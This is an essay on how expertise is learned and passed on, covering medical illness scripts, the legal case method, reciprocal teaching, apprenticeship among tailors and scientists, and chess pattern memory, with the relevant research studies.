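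By seeing patients, a doctor learns who tends to get a disease and in what circumstances, and the doctor's condensed knowledge of the disease becomes a script. After fitting a script to a patient, the doctor remembers the filled-in version as a separate case that may help with a later patient. The older knowledge of causes remains, and specialists working outside their own field go back to reasoning from it, much as students do.

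Some of the evidence comes from memory experiments. Boshuizen asked 48 students and 16 family doctors to read a case and recall it. Fourth- and fifth-year students remembered almost twice as much as second-years, but the family doctors remembered less than the older students. Schmidt and Boshuizen think the older students were working through the causes of each finding, which made the details memorable, while the doctors needed only enough detail to match the case to a script. They tested this by giving people either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes to recall what they knew about endocarditis before reading a case. The extra time helped students remember more of the case but made no difference for specialists.

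To check whether the doctors had simply forgotten their physiology, Boshuizen and Schmidt had 20 people think aloud about a patient with pancreatitis and then explain the disease. Experts mentioned less physiology than students while diagnosing, but what they mentioned overlapped more with their later explanations (56% for experts, 15% for novices). This suggests that the experts were using the knowledge in condensed form.

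Two studies by Hobus and colleagues show the importance of enabling conditions more clearly. In one, family doctors briefly saw a patient's chart, photograph and main complaint. Experienced doctors diagnosed almost 40% of the cases correctly, and beginners 27%. In the other, experienced doctors diagnosed twice as many cases correctly as beginners when they had all the information. Without the chart and photograph, the experienced doctors correctly diagnosed about half as many cases as before, while the beginners did only slightly worse.

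When Hobus and colleagues asked doctors to describe a typical patient with each disease, beginners mentioned 2.61 enabling conditions on average, compared with 3.07 for experienced doctors. Custers and colleagues infer that beginners have most of this knowledge but can't yet use it to diagnose. They are in a similar position to the students who remembered the fortress story but didn't think of it when they saw the radiation problem. If this inference is right, writing the script out for beginners will not be enough.

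Most of these studies compare people who differ in age, training and much else besides experience with patients. Schmidt and Boshuizen themselves call this a relatively weak method. The experiment that varied how long people thought about endocarditis is stronger, but it measured memory rather than diagnosis. Schmidt and Rikers (2007) acknowledge in *How expertise develops in medicine* that researchers still disagree about what role knowledge of disease mechanisms plays when doctors work on a case.

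### How one skin case affects the next

The claim that doctors rely on memories of individual patients has better experimental support. Much of that support comes from Geoffrey Norman and Lee Brooks, who had earlier proposed that people judge artificial grammar by comparing whole strings.

Schmidt and Boshuizen describe a 1988 experiment by Allen, Norman and Brooks in which first-year medical students learned rules for diagnosing six skin diseases. The students practised on 24 slides, with feedback after each attempt, and then diagnosed new ones. Some of the new slides were ambiguous. One might show lichen planus, an itchy rash, on a wrist, where it could pass for contact dermatitis. Some students had practised on a similar picture of lichen planus on a wrist, and others on a picture of contact dermatitis on a wrist that looked much the same.

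Students diagnosed the test slide correctly 94% of the time if they had seen a similar case of the right disease, and 38% of the time if they had seen a look-alike of the wrong disease. They had the rules in front of them, and the rules did not mention where on the body the rash was. The effect lasted through a week and further examples. The test slides were chosen to be confusable, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary patients. The two figures also don't show how much the good example helped and how much the bad one misled.

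*Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments in which residents and general practitioners were better at diagnosing a skin disorder if they had recently seen a similar-looking case of it. A different-looking case of the same disorder helped less, so the benefit did not come only from being reminded that the disorder exists. The benefit also appeared when the cases were two weeks apart.

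Brooks and colleagues varied how the doctors made their decisions, from giving a quick first impression to arguing for particular alternatives before choosing. The effect of similarity did not depend on the method. Young (2009) likewise found that similarity affects people even while they apply a diagnostic rule, and concluded that matching and rule-following may be less separate than researchers had assumed.

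Surface similarity was a poor guide in the story experiments, where a general and a doctor could face the same underlying problem. It is a much better guide in dermatology, because rashes that look alike often have the same cause. Doctors who rely on it usually benefit, but they sometimes make mistakes that no written rule would have produced.

### Choosing the cases and using them

Students therefore need to see each disease in several of its usual forms, along with other diseases that resemble it. Hospital placements don't reliably provide this. Schmidt and Boshuizen point out that a student who spends a short time on a specialised ward in winter sees whatever patients happen to be there. Teachers also tend to show students rare diseases and unusual cases of common ones, because students may not get another chance to see them. Schmidt and Boshuizen recommend concentrating on ordinary patients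 and stressing enabling conditions, which students seem to dismiss as less solid evidence than symptoms.

The order of the cases probably also matters. If every patient in a chapter has the same disease, the student knows the answer before reading the case and gets no practice in choosing between diagnoses. Mixing the diseases avoids this. Krasne's ECG software did so, but we can't tell from its results how much the mixing helped.

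A case also teaches little if the student never finds out whether the diagnosis was right. The 2026 study *The effectiveness of an integrated CBL and BOPPPS model in neurological nursing* warns that case-based learning may give uneven results without clear goals, a check on what students already know and organised feedback. Schmidt and Rikers want students on hospital placements to have plenty of time to discuss patients with other students and with experts.

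Teachers can also ask students to reason about a case as well as match it with earlier ones, but the evidence on this is mixed. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that 12 preclinical medical students did better when they relied on similarity, especially with atypical cases, whereas residents did better when they analysed the features. Twelve students are too few to settle the matter, but the result makes sense if beginners analyse badly. The experiment by Brooks and colleagues also suggests that asking for reasons will not by itself stop an earlier case from influencing the answer.

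One course did produce fuller scripts. In *Illness script development in pre-clinical education through case-based clinical reasoning training*, about 30 students wrote down what they knew about 15 illnesses. They averaged 14.5 statements for illnesses the course had covered through cases and 12.1 for the others. For the covered illnesses, a larger share of the statements concerned signs and symptoms (36% against 28%) and a smaller share concerned disease mechanisms (22% against 27%). This fits the theory that working on cases shifts attention away from mechanisms. But the students were listing facts, and the beginners in Hobus's study could also list facts that they failed to use.

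Trials of case-based learning as a whole often compare it with lectures. A systematic review by Vundum and Day (2025), *Evaluating the Efficacy of Case-Based Learning for Medical Oncology Trainees*, notes evidence that it works better than lectures for undergraduates, who also like it. The review cautions that this may not hold for qualified doctors in specialist training, who have longer placements and smaller groups. The 2026 nursing study cites a meta-analysis in which case-based learning improved Chinese nursing students' disposition to think critically. The size of the improvement varied with the quality of the cases and how well teachers carried out the method. This disposition is usually measured with a questionnaire about the student's attitudes, which does not test whether the student can make a correct diagnosis. *Impact of case-based learning on critical thinking dispositions in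 Chinese nursing education* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used this kind of questionnaire.

Comparing case teaching with lectures has a further drawback. All 15 randomised trials in Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Application of case-based learning in psychology teaching*, for example, compared case-based learning with traditional lectures. Students in case classes normally discuss problems and commit to answers, while students in lectures mostly listen. If the case classes do better, the discussion may explain the difference as much as the cases do.

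### Langdell's case method

American lawyers once learned mostly as apprentices to practising lawyers. Christopher Columbus Langdell, who became dean of Harvard Law School in 1870, replaced this with the study of decided cases. He thought a law teacher needed experience in learning law, not in using it in an office or a courtroom.

Langdell's 1871 casebook on contracts contained court decisions and no commentary. In its preface, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Law School Casebook*, he argued that law consists of a fairly small number of principles, each developed slowly through a series of cases, and that the best way to master a principle was to study those cases. He considered the vast majority of reported cases "useless and worse than useless" for this purpose, so someone had to select and arrange the rest. He also printed the cases because a large class could not share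 one library copy of each report.

Langdell taught *Payne v. Cave*, an English decision from 1789. A man bid £40 for some distilling equipment at an auction, then withdrew his bid before the hammer fell. The seller sued and lost. The court reasoned that a bid is only an offer, and that neither side is bound until the auctioneer accepts it by bringing down the hammer.

Langdell opened a class on this case by asking one student to state the facts, another to give the plaintiff's argument and a third to say whether he agreed (quoted in Davis 2009). Students had to work out for themselves what rule the decision stood for. It could be a narrow rule about auctions or a broad one about all offers, and the facts alone do not determine which.

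Teachers then test the rule by changing the facts. Davis and Steinglass (1997), in *A Dialogue About Socratic Teaching*, divide a typical modern class into stating the case, a closed hypothetical, an open hypothetical and a discussion of the reasoning itself. A closed hypothetical for *Payne v. Cave* might have the bidder change his mind just after the hammer falls, in which case the court's reasoning makes him liable. In an open hypothetical, a seller might promise by letter to keep an offer open until Friday, then withdraw it on Wednesday. The broad rule would allow the withdrawal, but a student could object that the buyer relied on a promise that no auction bidder makes. Students who want to resist the broad rule must then explain which difference matters and why.

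Rakoff, who teaches contracts at Harvard, describes the case method as working from particular facts to general principles and back. Law exams may reward a narrower skill. According to *Exam Writing Instruction in a Classroom Near You*, a traditional law exam mainly calls for applying rules to facts, even though lawyers also reason by comparing a new dispute directly with a decided one.

### Training in judgement and its critics

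Anthony Kronman, a law professor at Yale, gave an influential defence of teaching by cases. In *The Socratic Method and the Development of the Moral Imagination*, Kronman (1993) concedes that a textbook could state the settled rules more directly. But he argues that lawyers get into difficulty where principles of similar weight conflict, and that students need practice in deciding such conflicts.

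Kronman's main argument is that repeatedly playing different roles changes how students see a dispute as well as how they think about it. A teacher may ask a student to defend a party whose position the student dislikes, and a moment later ask whether the judge was right. The student has to look for the strengths of each side and then set sympathy aside to reach a decision. Published opinions suit this exercise because they are incomplete. They often make the losing side look weak but usually include some facts in its favour, so students have to rebuild its argument themselves.

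Some students told Kronman's generation of teachers that learning to argue any side felt like losing their souls. Kronman takes the complaint seriously, but replies that students must also act as the judge, who has to reach a decision and justify it publicly. He believes taking this role keeps them from becoming cynical. His account is plausible and carefully argued, but he provides no measurements to show whether students' judgement improves.

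The best-known criticism is *Educating Lawyers*, a 2007 report by the Carnegie Foundation, an American education research centre. It drew on fieldwork at 16 American and Canadian law schools in 1999–2000, according to the Carnegie Foundation's *Legal Education Study*. The report also found that case discussion teaches legal thinking quickly and well, as Wegner, who co-wrote it, recalls in *The Carnegie Foundation's Educating Lawyers*. Students reason aloud, so teachers can see where they go wrong and give less help as they improve.

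The report criticized most law schools for paying only casual attention to using legal thinking in practice and giving little effective support for ethical and social skills. According to the report's summary, as quoted by Inside Higher Ed, teachers who raised questions of social need or justice "almost always treated" them "as addenda". Wegner adds that students get bored once they have mastered the technique, and that the method has no obvious way to become more advanced. In a 2010 survey she cites, more than 40% of third-year students felt unprepared to deal with clients' needs.

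McMahon (2023) goes further, arguing that students learn to pull rules out of old cases and sort new facts under them, and that teachers seldom ask whether the result is right. Kronman says almost the opposite, that classes spend disproportionate time on whether the judge decided correctly. They may be describing different teachers. They may also mean different things by "correctly", since a decision can follow from earlier cases and still treat people badly.

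Controlled evidence could help settle some of this, but there is very little. Ogloff, Lyon and colleagues (1999), in *More Than Learning to Think Like a Lawyer*, counted well over a thousand articles on legal education since 1965 and found that relatively few people had done empirical research. Researchers have since tested students before and after ordinary case teaching and found that the class as a whole did not get significantly better at comparing one case with another.

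In one first-year law course, 82 students were randomly divided into two groups. In the fifth week of a six-week unit, one group wrote explanations of why various answers about a case were right or wrong, and received individual comments a week later. The other group did a problem-solving exercise and had a class discussion. Only the group that wrote explanations had improved significantly by the next test. But the difference between the groups was of borderline statistical significance, and both groups did equally well in the final exam. This is weak evidence that feedback helps, and it does not show whether cases teach law better than a textbook.

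### Outcomes in medicine, reasons in law

A medical student who diagnoses endocarditis can often find out whether bacteria grew in the blood culture. This is good feedback because it doesn't depend on how well the student argued for the diagnosis. But the result doesn't show which features of the patient should have led to the diagnosis, so someone has to point them out or the student has to infer them from many patients.

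A law student has no test like a blood culture to confirm an answer. Kronman observes that a law case is by nature a disagreement, whereas a patient's symptoms are not. A higher court may overturn a decision, but it does so by giving more arguments. However, the student can read the judge's reasons, which are written for people who were not in court and so include much of the explanation that a medical teacher would have to add. These reasons are still incomplete, because a judge has cause to play down the losing side and may not know how the rule will work in later disputes.

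The two fields also use earlier cases differently. A lawyer who relies on *Payne v. Cave* has to name it and argue that the new dispute resembles it in the ways that matter, and the other side can dispute the resemblance. A doctor whose diagnosis is influenced by a rash seen two weeks earlier may not mention that patient in the notes, or even be aware of the influence. A colleague who reads the notes then cannot check whether the two rashes were alike.

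## Apprenticeship and what direct contact adds

Apprenticeship means learning by doing real tasks beside an expert who demonstrates the work, corrects mistakes and gradually withdraws help. For example, a trainee can ask a doctor which earlier patient influenced a diagnosis, something a colleague couldn't tell from the doctor's notes. The trainee can also examine the next patient while the doctor watches.

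Collins, Brown and Newman (1986), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, proposed bringing apprenticeship into ordinary classrooms. (This is the cognitive scientist Allan Collins, not the sociologist Harry Collins who studied the TEA laser.) In their view, the main obstacle is that the thinking in school subjects is hidden. A tailor's apprentice can watch the master sew, and a mistake shows in the finished trousers. When a class reads a paragraph, neither teacher nor pupils can see how the other understands it, so both have to say aloud much of what they would normally think silently.

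Collins and his colleagues also wanted to change how learners get their tasks. They considered it very inefficient for an apprentice's practice to depend on customers' orders, as it does in a workshop. A teacher can instead choose tasks that illustrate a method and set harder ones as the pupils improve.

### Six methods in one reading lesson

*Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a 1991 article co-written by Allan Collins and published by the American Federation of Teachers, lists six teaching methods: modelling, coaching, scaffolding, articulation, reflection and exploration. One of its examples is reciprocal teaching, a way to teach reading comprehension. A small group silently reads a paragraph. One person then acts as teacher by asking a question about the paragraph, summarising it, clearing up anything confusing and predicting what comes next. The adult and the pupils take turns in this role.

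In the lesson that AFT prints, a pupil called Chantel acts as teacher and summarises a passage about how crows imitate other animals and play hide and seek. The adult reminds her to give only the most important parts, and after her summary says that it could be shorter. This is coaching, which means watching learners work and responding with hints, reminders and feedback.

Chantel's summary named all three animals. The adult points out that the passage contains a list and replaces the list with "animal sounds". This is modelling, in which an expert does part of the task where the learners can see how it is done.

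When an adult asks Chantel for a question about a passage, she replies that there aren't any in it, and seems to expect to find one printed there. The adult later asks her an easier question, about the topic of the second paragraph, and she says it is about the games crows play. Another pupil then turns her answer into a question about which games they are. The adult's easier question is an example of scaffolding, which means simplifying or taking over the part of a task that a learner can't yet manage.

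Another pupil, Shirley, has worked out that "mimic" means "imitate". The adult asks how she knew and gets the group to find the sentence that explains the word. The adult is using articulation, which means getting learners to put their knowledge and reasoning into words.

Reflection means comparing your own performance with someone else's. For example, when a pupil says that crows do things like people do, the adult suggests the question "How are crows like people?" The pupils have just tried to think of questions themselves, which should help them notice why the adult's is better.

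Exploration, in which learners set their own problems, hardly appears in the lesson. One pupil imagines playing tag with a crow to see what it would do, but the adult moves on to the summary. AFT's example of exploration is sending pupils to the library to investigate why the stock market crashed in 1929.

Someone could have written down the model summary and the meaning of "mimic" before the lesson. It would have been much harder to prepare a useful reply to Chantel's idea that questions are things you find in a passage, because nobody knew she had that idea until she spoke.

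### How Charles learned to ask a question

*Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Fostering and Comprehension-Monitoring Activities* (Palincsar and Brown, 1984) records pupils over about 20 days of reciprocal teaching lessons. One of them, Charles, was in seventh grade but had roughly the reading comprehension of a typical third-grader.

On the first day, Charles could not make up a question about a passage on pit vipers. The teacher suggested starting with "why", and when that failed she gave him a complete question to repeat. He got it right on his third attempt. On day 4, when the passage was about a spider's mate, she waited until he had produced most of the parts of a question, then put them in order for him. On day 7 he made up his own question about molten rock, and she corrected only the opening words. By day 11 he was asking two good questions at once, and she told him to ask them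 separately. On day 15, without any help, he asked why scientists go to the South Pole.

This resembles removing steps from a worked example, except that the teacher decided how much help to remove after hearing what Charles had just said.

Each day the pupils also read a new passage alone and answered ten questions from memory. Charles began at 30% correct, reached 60% on day 5 and 70% on day 10, and was scoring 80% to 90% by day 15. In general, pupils improved first in the lessons and then on these tests. Palincsar and Brown took this as a sign that the pupils were learning to do alone what they had first done with help.

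Mary's difficulty was different, because she could already ask questions and summarise but apparently wasn't doing so when she read alone. In the first five days, her teacher judged 90% of her questions and 95% of her summaries adequate, yet she had scored 0% on the tests before the lessons began. After practising these skills on real passages, she scored 70% to 80%. Telling her how to write a summary would probably have achieved little, much as the students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments gained little from a story they remembered but did not think to use.

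### The effect depends on the test

Palincsar and Brown's first study compared four groups of six poor readers. One group had reciprocal teaching, a second practised finding the answers to questions in the text with a teacher's help, a third only took the daily tests, and a fourth stayed in its usual classes. Five of the six students who had reciprocal teaching reached 70% to 80% on the daily tests, about the same as average readers (75%), and the sixth went from 10% to 50%. These gains lasted at least eight weeks. None of the other groups improved reliably.

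The pupils also did better on tests in their ordinary science and social studies lessons, where they did not know the tests were part of a study. Their scores rose from about 20% to 60%. They became better at spotting sentences that made no sense in a story, but not at rating which parts mattered most.

The group of six pupils was very small, Palincsar taught them herself, and two of the comparison groups joined the study six months later. In a second study, four ordinary teachers used the method with 21 pupils, whose scores rose from about 40% to 80%. That study had no untaught comparison group. However, each class was tested for a different number of days before starting the lessons, and scores rose once the lessons began.

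*Reciprocal Teaching* (Rosenshine and Meister, 1994) reviewed 16 studies of the method. The median effect was 0.88 standard deviations on comprehension tests that the studies' researchers wrote themselves, but 0.32 on standardised tests. The first effect would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group ahead of about 81% of that group, and the second ahead of only about 63%.

The researchers' own tests probably resembled the lessons more closely than standardised tests did. Palincsar and Brown's pupils practised predicting a teacher's questions about short passages, then answered such questions in the test. A standardised test also draws on vocabulary, which improved by only a month among their first six pupils. Those pupils' standardised comprehension scores rose by an average of 15 months, but the school had tested them in groups before the lessons and an examiner tested them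 individually afterwards. If the aim is to understand any text, 0.32 is the more informative figure.

*Reciprocal Teaching*, a 1993 review, covered 19 experiments. Results were usually stronger when teachers explained the four strategies before the dialogues began, so direct contact seems to work better when some rules are stated. Most of the results for below-average pupils, whom the method was designed to help, were not statistically significant.

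*Reciprocal Reading effectiveness trial* (Torres Blas, Forsyth and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the method in 295 English primary schools. The pupils could read words accurately but had trouble understanding them. Groups of four to eight met twice a week for at least 12 weeks. On a standardised test, the effect was only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.117). An exploratory analysis suggested that pupils had improved at understanding sentences but not whole passages, which were the programme's main target.

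A 2019 trial of the same programme found an effect of 0.14. The programme's developers closely supported the schools in that trial, but in the later one they mostly relied on trainers to pass the method on to school staff. Torres Blas and colleagues note that programmes commonly become less effective at scale, and that some comparison schools were using other reading programmes, which would also make the effect look smaller.

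The teachers in Palincsar's second study got much more than written instructions. She left them several pages of directions, but she had also shown them a video, rehearsed awkward moments with them and taught a practice group alongside them, and she checked on their lessons every week. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this contact explains the larger effects.

### Tailors, butchers and a place in the work

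Charles's teacher planned his lessons, but many apprentices learn with hardly any. The anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger call this way of learning legitimate peripheral participation. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* describes it as joining a community by absorbing how its members act and think. Newcomers' participation is legitimate because they have an accepted place in the real work, and peripheral because they do only part of it.

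In the 1970s Lave studied tailors in Monrovia, Liberia. In *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice*, she counted 250 masters and apprentices in Tailors' Alley, mostly making cheap trousers on foot-powered sewing machines. Several masters worked in each shop, in view of the apprentices. Apprenticeships lasted five years on average, according to Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"*, a collection of extracts from Lave and Wenger's book.

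Apprentices began with hats and children's underwear and ended with a formal suit called the Higher Heights. They learned the steps for each garment in reverse order, first sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewing the pieces together, and finally cutting the cloth. By the time they cut out a pair of trousers, they had handled finished pairs and knew how the pieces fitted, so they could see why each piece had its shape. This order also kept beginners away from the most serious mistakes, because a badly sewn button is easy to replace but a badly cut piece of cloth may be useless.

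The masters did little that looked like teaching. They usually took on new apprentices several years apart, so a beginner worked near someone slightly more advanced as well as the masters. Lave suspects that outsiders credit teaching for much of what apprentices learn from people only a little ahead of them.

At least 85% of the apprentices finished and went on working as tailors. This is good evidence that the arrangement worked for people who were very poor. But Lave did not compare the arrangement with another way of training tailors, so the completion rate doesn't show that more teaching would have been wasted or that five years were necessary.

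Apprentices can work in the same place as experts and still learn little from them. Lave and Wenger contrast the tailors with butchers' apprentices in American supermarkets, whom Hannah Marshall had studied in 1972. Managers put the apprentices to work wrapping meat, which was immediately useful to the shop but left them little chance to watch or practise the skilled work. In one supermarket, the apprentices could not see the experienced butchers cutting from where they wrapped. Their trade school lessons included skills that supermarkets no longer used.

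Employers have a reason to keep an apprentice wrapping meat all day, since it gives them cheap labour. Experienced workers can hinder apprentices too. Lave and Wenger also mention steel construction apprentices whose older colleagues treated them so roughly that it interfered with their learning.

### Does knowledge stay where people learned it?

Lave concluded from the tailors that what people learn is bound up with taking part in a particular activity, a view called situated learning. Lave considers transfer "an extraordinarily narrow and barren account" of how people get by in different settings. If situated learning is right, a message may leave out most of the knowledge people gain in the workshop.

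John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon attacked this view in 1996 in *Situated Learning and Education*. They attributed four claims to its supporters:

- Action depends on the concrete situation in which it happens.
- Knowledge does not transfer between tasks.
- Training in abstractions is of little use.
- Teaching should take place in complex, social settings.

Anderson, Reder and Simon argued that each of these claims was at best partly true. Some skills stay tied to the place where people learned them, but others transfer well, depending on what the two tasks have in common and how people practised. Abstract teaching can also be very effective when it comes with examples. In a classic experiment, boys threw darts at a target under water. Those who had been taught how water bends light did no better than the others at first, but they adapted better when the experimenter changed the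 depth. Anderson, Reder and Simon also cited Biederman and Shiffrar's chick-sexing instructions as an example of effective abstract teaching. They pointed out, too, that people can often learn part of a job more efficiently alone than in a social setting.

James Greeno replied in 1997 that supporters of situated learning did not hold the four claims in this form. He said they did not deny that someone could use knowledge in a new setting, but wanted to explain what about the original and new activities, and the person's part in them, made this possible. In 2000 Greeno wrote a paper with Anderson, Reder and Simon setting out what they agreed on, including that both individual and social studies of learning are worth doing.

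Greeno's reply makes situated learning easier to defend, but it also weakens the case that skills can't be taught through messages. If knowledge can transfer between activities that are alike in the right ways, then we have to test case by case whether a written lesson works. Allan Collins and his colleagues had already taken a middle position. They wanted pupils to learn skills by using them, but also to practise them in varied settings while the teacher pointed out the common principles. Kirschner and Hendrick (2020), in *"Cognitive Apprenticeship" Revisited*, add that a book or a documentary can be a very good way to learn facts.

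### A laser and a crystal

Scientists are good at learning from writing and have strong reasons to describe their methods fully, so their failures to copy one another suggest that written instruction has limits. In Harry Collins's study of the TEA laser, no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Laboratories also failed when their only contact was someone who had never built the laser, and even contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

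This suggests that people who had built a laser had the useful knowledge, and that a conversation passed on only some of it. But Collins studied only a few laboratories, and the ones most determined to build a laser may also have tried hardest to visit people who had already built one.

His later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), followed a measurement instead of a machine. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors made of a material that keeps ringing for a long time after being struck, because such a material produces less disruptive noise. They measure this property by its quality factor, Q. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the strength of its ringing falls to about 37% after

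t = Q / (πf)

seconds. Russian physicists had measured a Q of about 400 million for sapphire. At 30,000 vibrations a second, a crystal that good would take about 70 minutes to fade to 37%. Almost any extra friction will shorten this, including friction where the crystal touches the thread it hangs from.

For about 20 years, nobody in the West managed to repeat the Russian result, and some doubted it. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after Russian and British physicists had spent time in each other's laboratories. The visitors could see, among other things, how the Russians chose, fixed and greased the thread. One way to grease it was to run it over the skin beside the nose.

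Much of the missing knowledge was relational, in Collins's terms. Some of it was also easier to point at than to describe. And the Russians may have done some things without realising they mattered, as with the short lead in the laser.

Visits helped with most of these and also gave the Glasgow physicists a reason to trust the Russian figures. Trust matters because people who doubt a result give up sooner when their own attempts fail. As a partial remedy, Collins suggested that scientific reports state how long the experimenters took to make the measurement work, since readers who know that success took many months are less likely to give up after a bad week.

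### Passing a skill down a chain

Studies of real workshops and laboratories can't easily separate watching from being taught. Thomas Morgan and colleagues (2015) separated the two in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*. They asked 184 adults to make sharp stone flakes like those early humans made about 2.5 million years ago. The maker holds a stone core and strikes it with another stone. The blow has to land close to the edge, at a place where the core's surfaces meet at a suitable angle, which beginners find hard to judge.

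The participants learned in chains, so that each person's pupil became the next person's tutor. The chains used five ways of passing on the skill:

| Channel | What the pupil got |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | The tutor's finished flakes, but no sight of the tutor |
| Imitation | A view of the tutor making flakes, with no interaction |
| Basic teaching | Also help such as slowing down or adjusting the pupil's grip |
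| Gesture | Also any gestures, but no speech |
| Speech | Also talking |

Morgan and colleagues used six measures of performance, including the number and quality of the flakes. Teaching improved transmission, and speech improved it most. Watching was not clearly better than studying finished flakes.

This seems to contradict the tailors' experience, probably because the pupils had only a few minutes to learn, while Lave's apprentices watched for years and tried things out in between. A beginner may need time to see what matters in an expert's movements, and a tutor who says "hit nearer the edge" can save them that time.

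The benefit of speech doesn't show that writing would have worked as well, because the tutors who talked could also see their pupils, adjust their grip and answer them. A sixth group that received only written instructions would have been a better test of how much people can learn from a message alone.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, came closer to testing messages. Each participant tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes. Two things affected its speed. Moving a weight m closer to the centre reduces its contribution to the wheel's moment of inertia,

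I = Σmr²

where r is the weight's distance from the centre, so less of the available energy goes into spinning the wheel. Placing the weights unevenly also moves the centre of mass, which can give the wheel a faster start.

Each participant had five attempts. The next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds, but never met the previous participant. Over five steps the wheels became faster, but people did not get better at predicting which of two wheels would win. They had made small improvements to the good examples they inherited without knowing why those examples worked.

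In other chains, people also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast, but these chains did no better. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who received one tended to try arrangements that fitted it, so they learned more about that factor and less about the other. A mistaken or incomplete explanation can therefore hinder the next learner, even when it comes with a good example.

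The participants were much like bounded workers, since each made a brief contribution and passed on only a short record. But the task suited them unusually well, because a whole solution consisted of just four positions and everyone immediately got an exact score from the wheel. A pupil learning to summarise a passage gets no such score without a teacher.

### Four things that contact supplies

Someone who works beside an expert sees more of the work, has their own errors corrected, gets answers to questions nobody foresaw, and has more time to learn. These benefits usually come together, but a system that passes messages between strangers may be able to provide some of them separately.

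Observation is probably the easiest part of apprenticeship to supply without direct contact. AFT describes how the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld invited students to bring him difficult problems and tried to solve them in front of the class. The students sometimes saw him get stuck, which a textbook solution would have hidden. A full recording could show the same false starts to people who were not there. But AFT argues that pupils get more from watching after they have tried the task themselves, because they then know where the difficulty lies, so the recording would have to reach them after that attempt.

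Some help with errors can also be written down. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter gave children cards with openings such as "An even better idea is..." for planning essays, and developed similar prompts for revising them. Collins and colleagues report that children who had these prompts, along with demonstrations and discussion of their own thinking, revised their ideas ten times as often. Every child can use the same cards, so this scaffolding would fit in a message. But the cards don't show which prompt a child needs or when the child no longer needs it. In Scardamalia and Bereiter's lessons, the teacher and classmates listened to each child plan an essay and pointed out problems the child had missed.

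When an unforeseen question comes up, the learner needs access to someone who knows the answer. A written exchange can provide this if it allows replies. It works less well when the learner doesn't know there is anything to ask, as with the physicists who were unaware that the thread mattered. The Russian experimenters could notice an unsuitable thread in a visitor's apparatus, but they were unlikely to receive a letter asking about it.

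Time is the hardest of the four to divide among several people. The English reading trial called for at least 20 sessions within 12 weeks. The Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that funded the trial, reports in its summary, *FFT Reciprocal Reading*, that pupils who kept to this schedule made roughly two months more progress than the average pupil on the programme. This evidence is only suggestive, because schools that managed the full schedule may also have been better organised in other ways.

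Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a US Navy helicopter carrier, which Lave and Wenger quote, shows why it matters that the same person stays. When the ship enters a harbour, six quartermasters share the job of plotting its position. Some measure the water's depth or take bearings on landmarks, and others combine the results on a chart. No one person does the whole calculation, so this looks a little like factored cognition. But new quartermasters move through the six positions in order, from the instruments towards the chart, and need about a year to learn the basics. A sailor who plots bearings on the chart has usually spent months taking them and has some chance of noticing when one looks wrong, while a bounded worker in the same position would have only the number to go on.

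## How many examples expertise takes and whether a bounded worker could hold them

An apprentice who spends years beside an expert sees a great many cases. If the expert's skill consists largely of remembered patterns, the number of patterns matters, because a bounded worker has only minutes to take in what the apprentice took years to collect. Psychologists have tried hardest to count these patterns in chess, where ratings measure skill fairly precisely and anyone can write down a whole position.

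### Five seconds at a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared chess masters with weaker players and found that the masters considered about as many moves, perhaps fewer, but thought of better ones. They could also look at a position for five seconds and then put nearly all the pieces back from memory.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On middle-game positions from real games, with about 25 pieces, the master put back about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master had no advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore did not come simply from a better memory. It did not depend on knowing particular games either, since in a further test he recognised four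 of nine positions but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%).

Chase and Simon attributed the master's advantage to chunks, familiar patterns that an expert recognises and remembers as one unit. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they also had the players copy positions that stayed in view. Players glanced at the position, placed a few pieces and glanced again. The pieces they placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds. In the memory test, pieces placed less than two seconds apart tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related about as often as expected by chance. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of two seconds as the boundary of a chunk.

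The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. Most of his chunks were of a few very common types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its pawns. He also recalled more chunks per position than the others, nearly eight compared with five or six, which the theory had not predicted.

The study had only one player at each level. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, add that the master was out of practice and that players picked up several pieces at once, so the number of pieces a hand could hold may have limited the measured chunk size. When they repeated the study on a computer screen, the masters' largest chunks averaged about 17 pieces.

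The result for random boards also needed correcting. Gobet and Simon's *Five Seconds or Sixty?* tested 20 players and fitted curves to the results. On random boards, the curves put recall after one second at 19% for masters and 9% for strong amateurs. For real positions the figures were 71% and 25%. A random board contains a few familiar small patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them.

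### From a recall score to a number of patterns

Researchers have estimated the number of chunks a master knows only indirectly. They build a program that recalls positions by recognising stored patterns, then work out how many patterns it would need to do as well as a person.

In 1973, Simon and Gilmartin estimated that a chess master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. They extrapolated from the results of a program called MAPP, which recalled positions about as well as a strong amateur. Later writers often replaced this range with a single figure of 50,000, which is roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows.

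The psychologist Dennis Holding thought as few as 2,500 patterns might be enough. A king on g1 behind three pawns looks much like a king on g8 behind three pawns of the other colour, so one stored pattern might cover both, as well as the same group shifted a few squares along the board.

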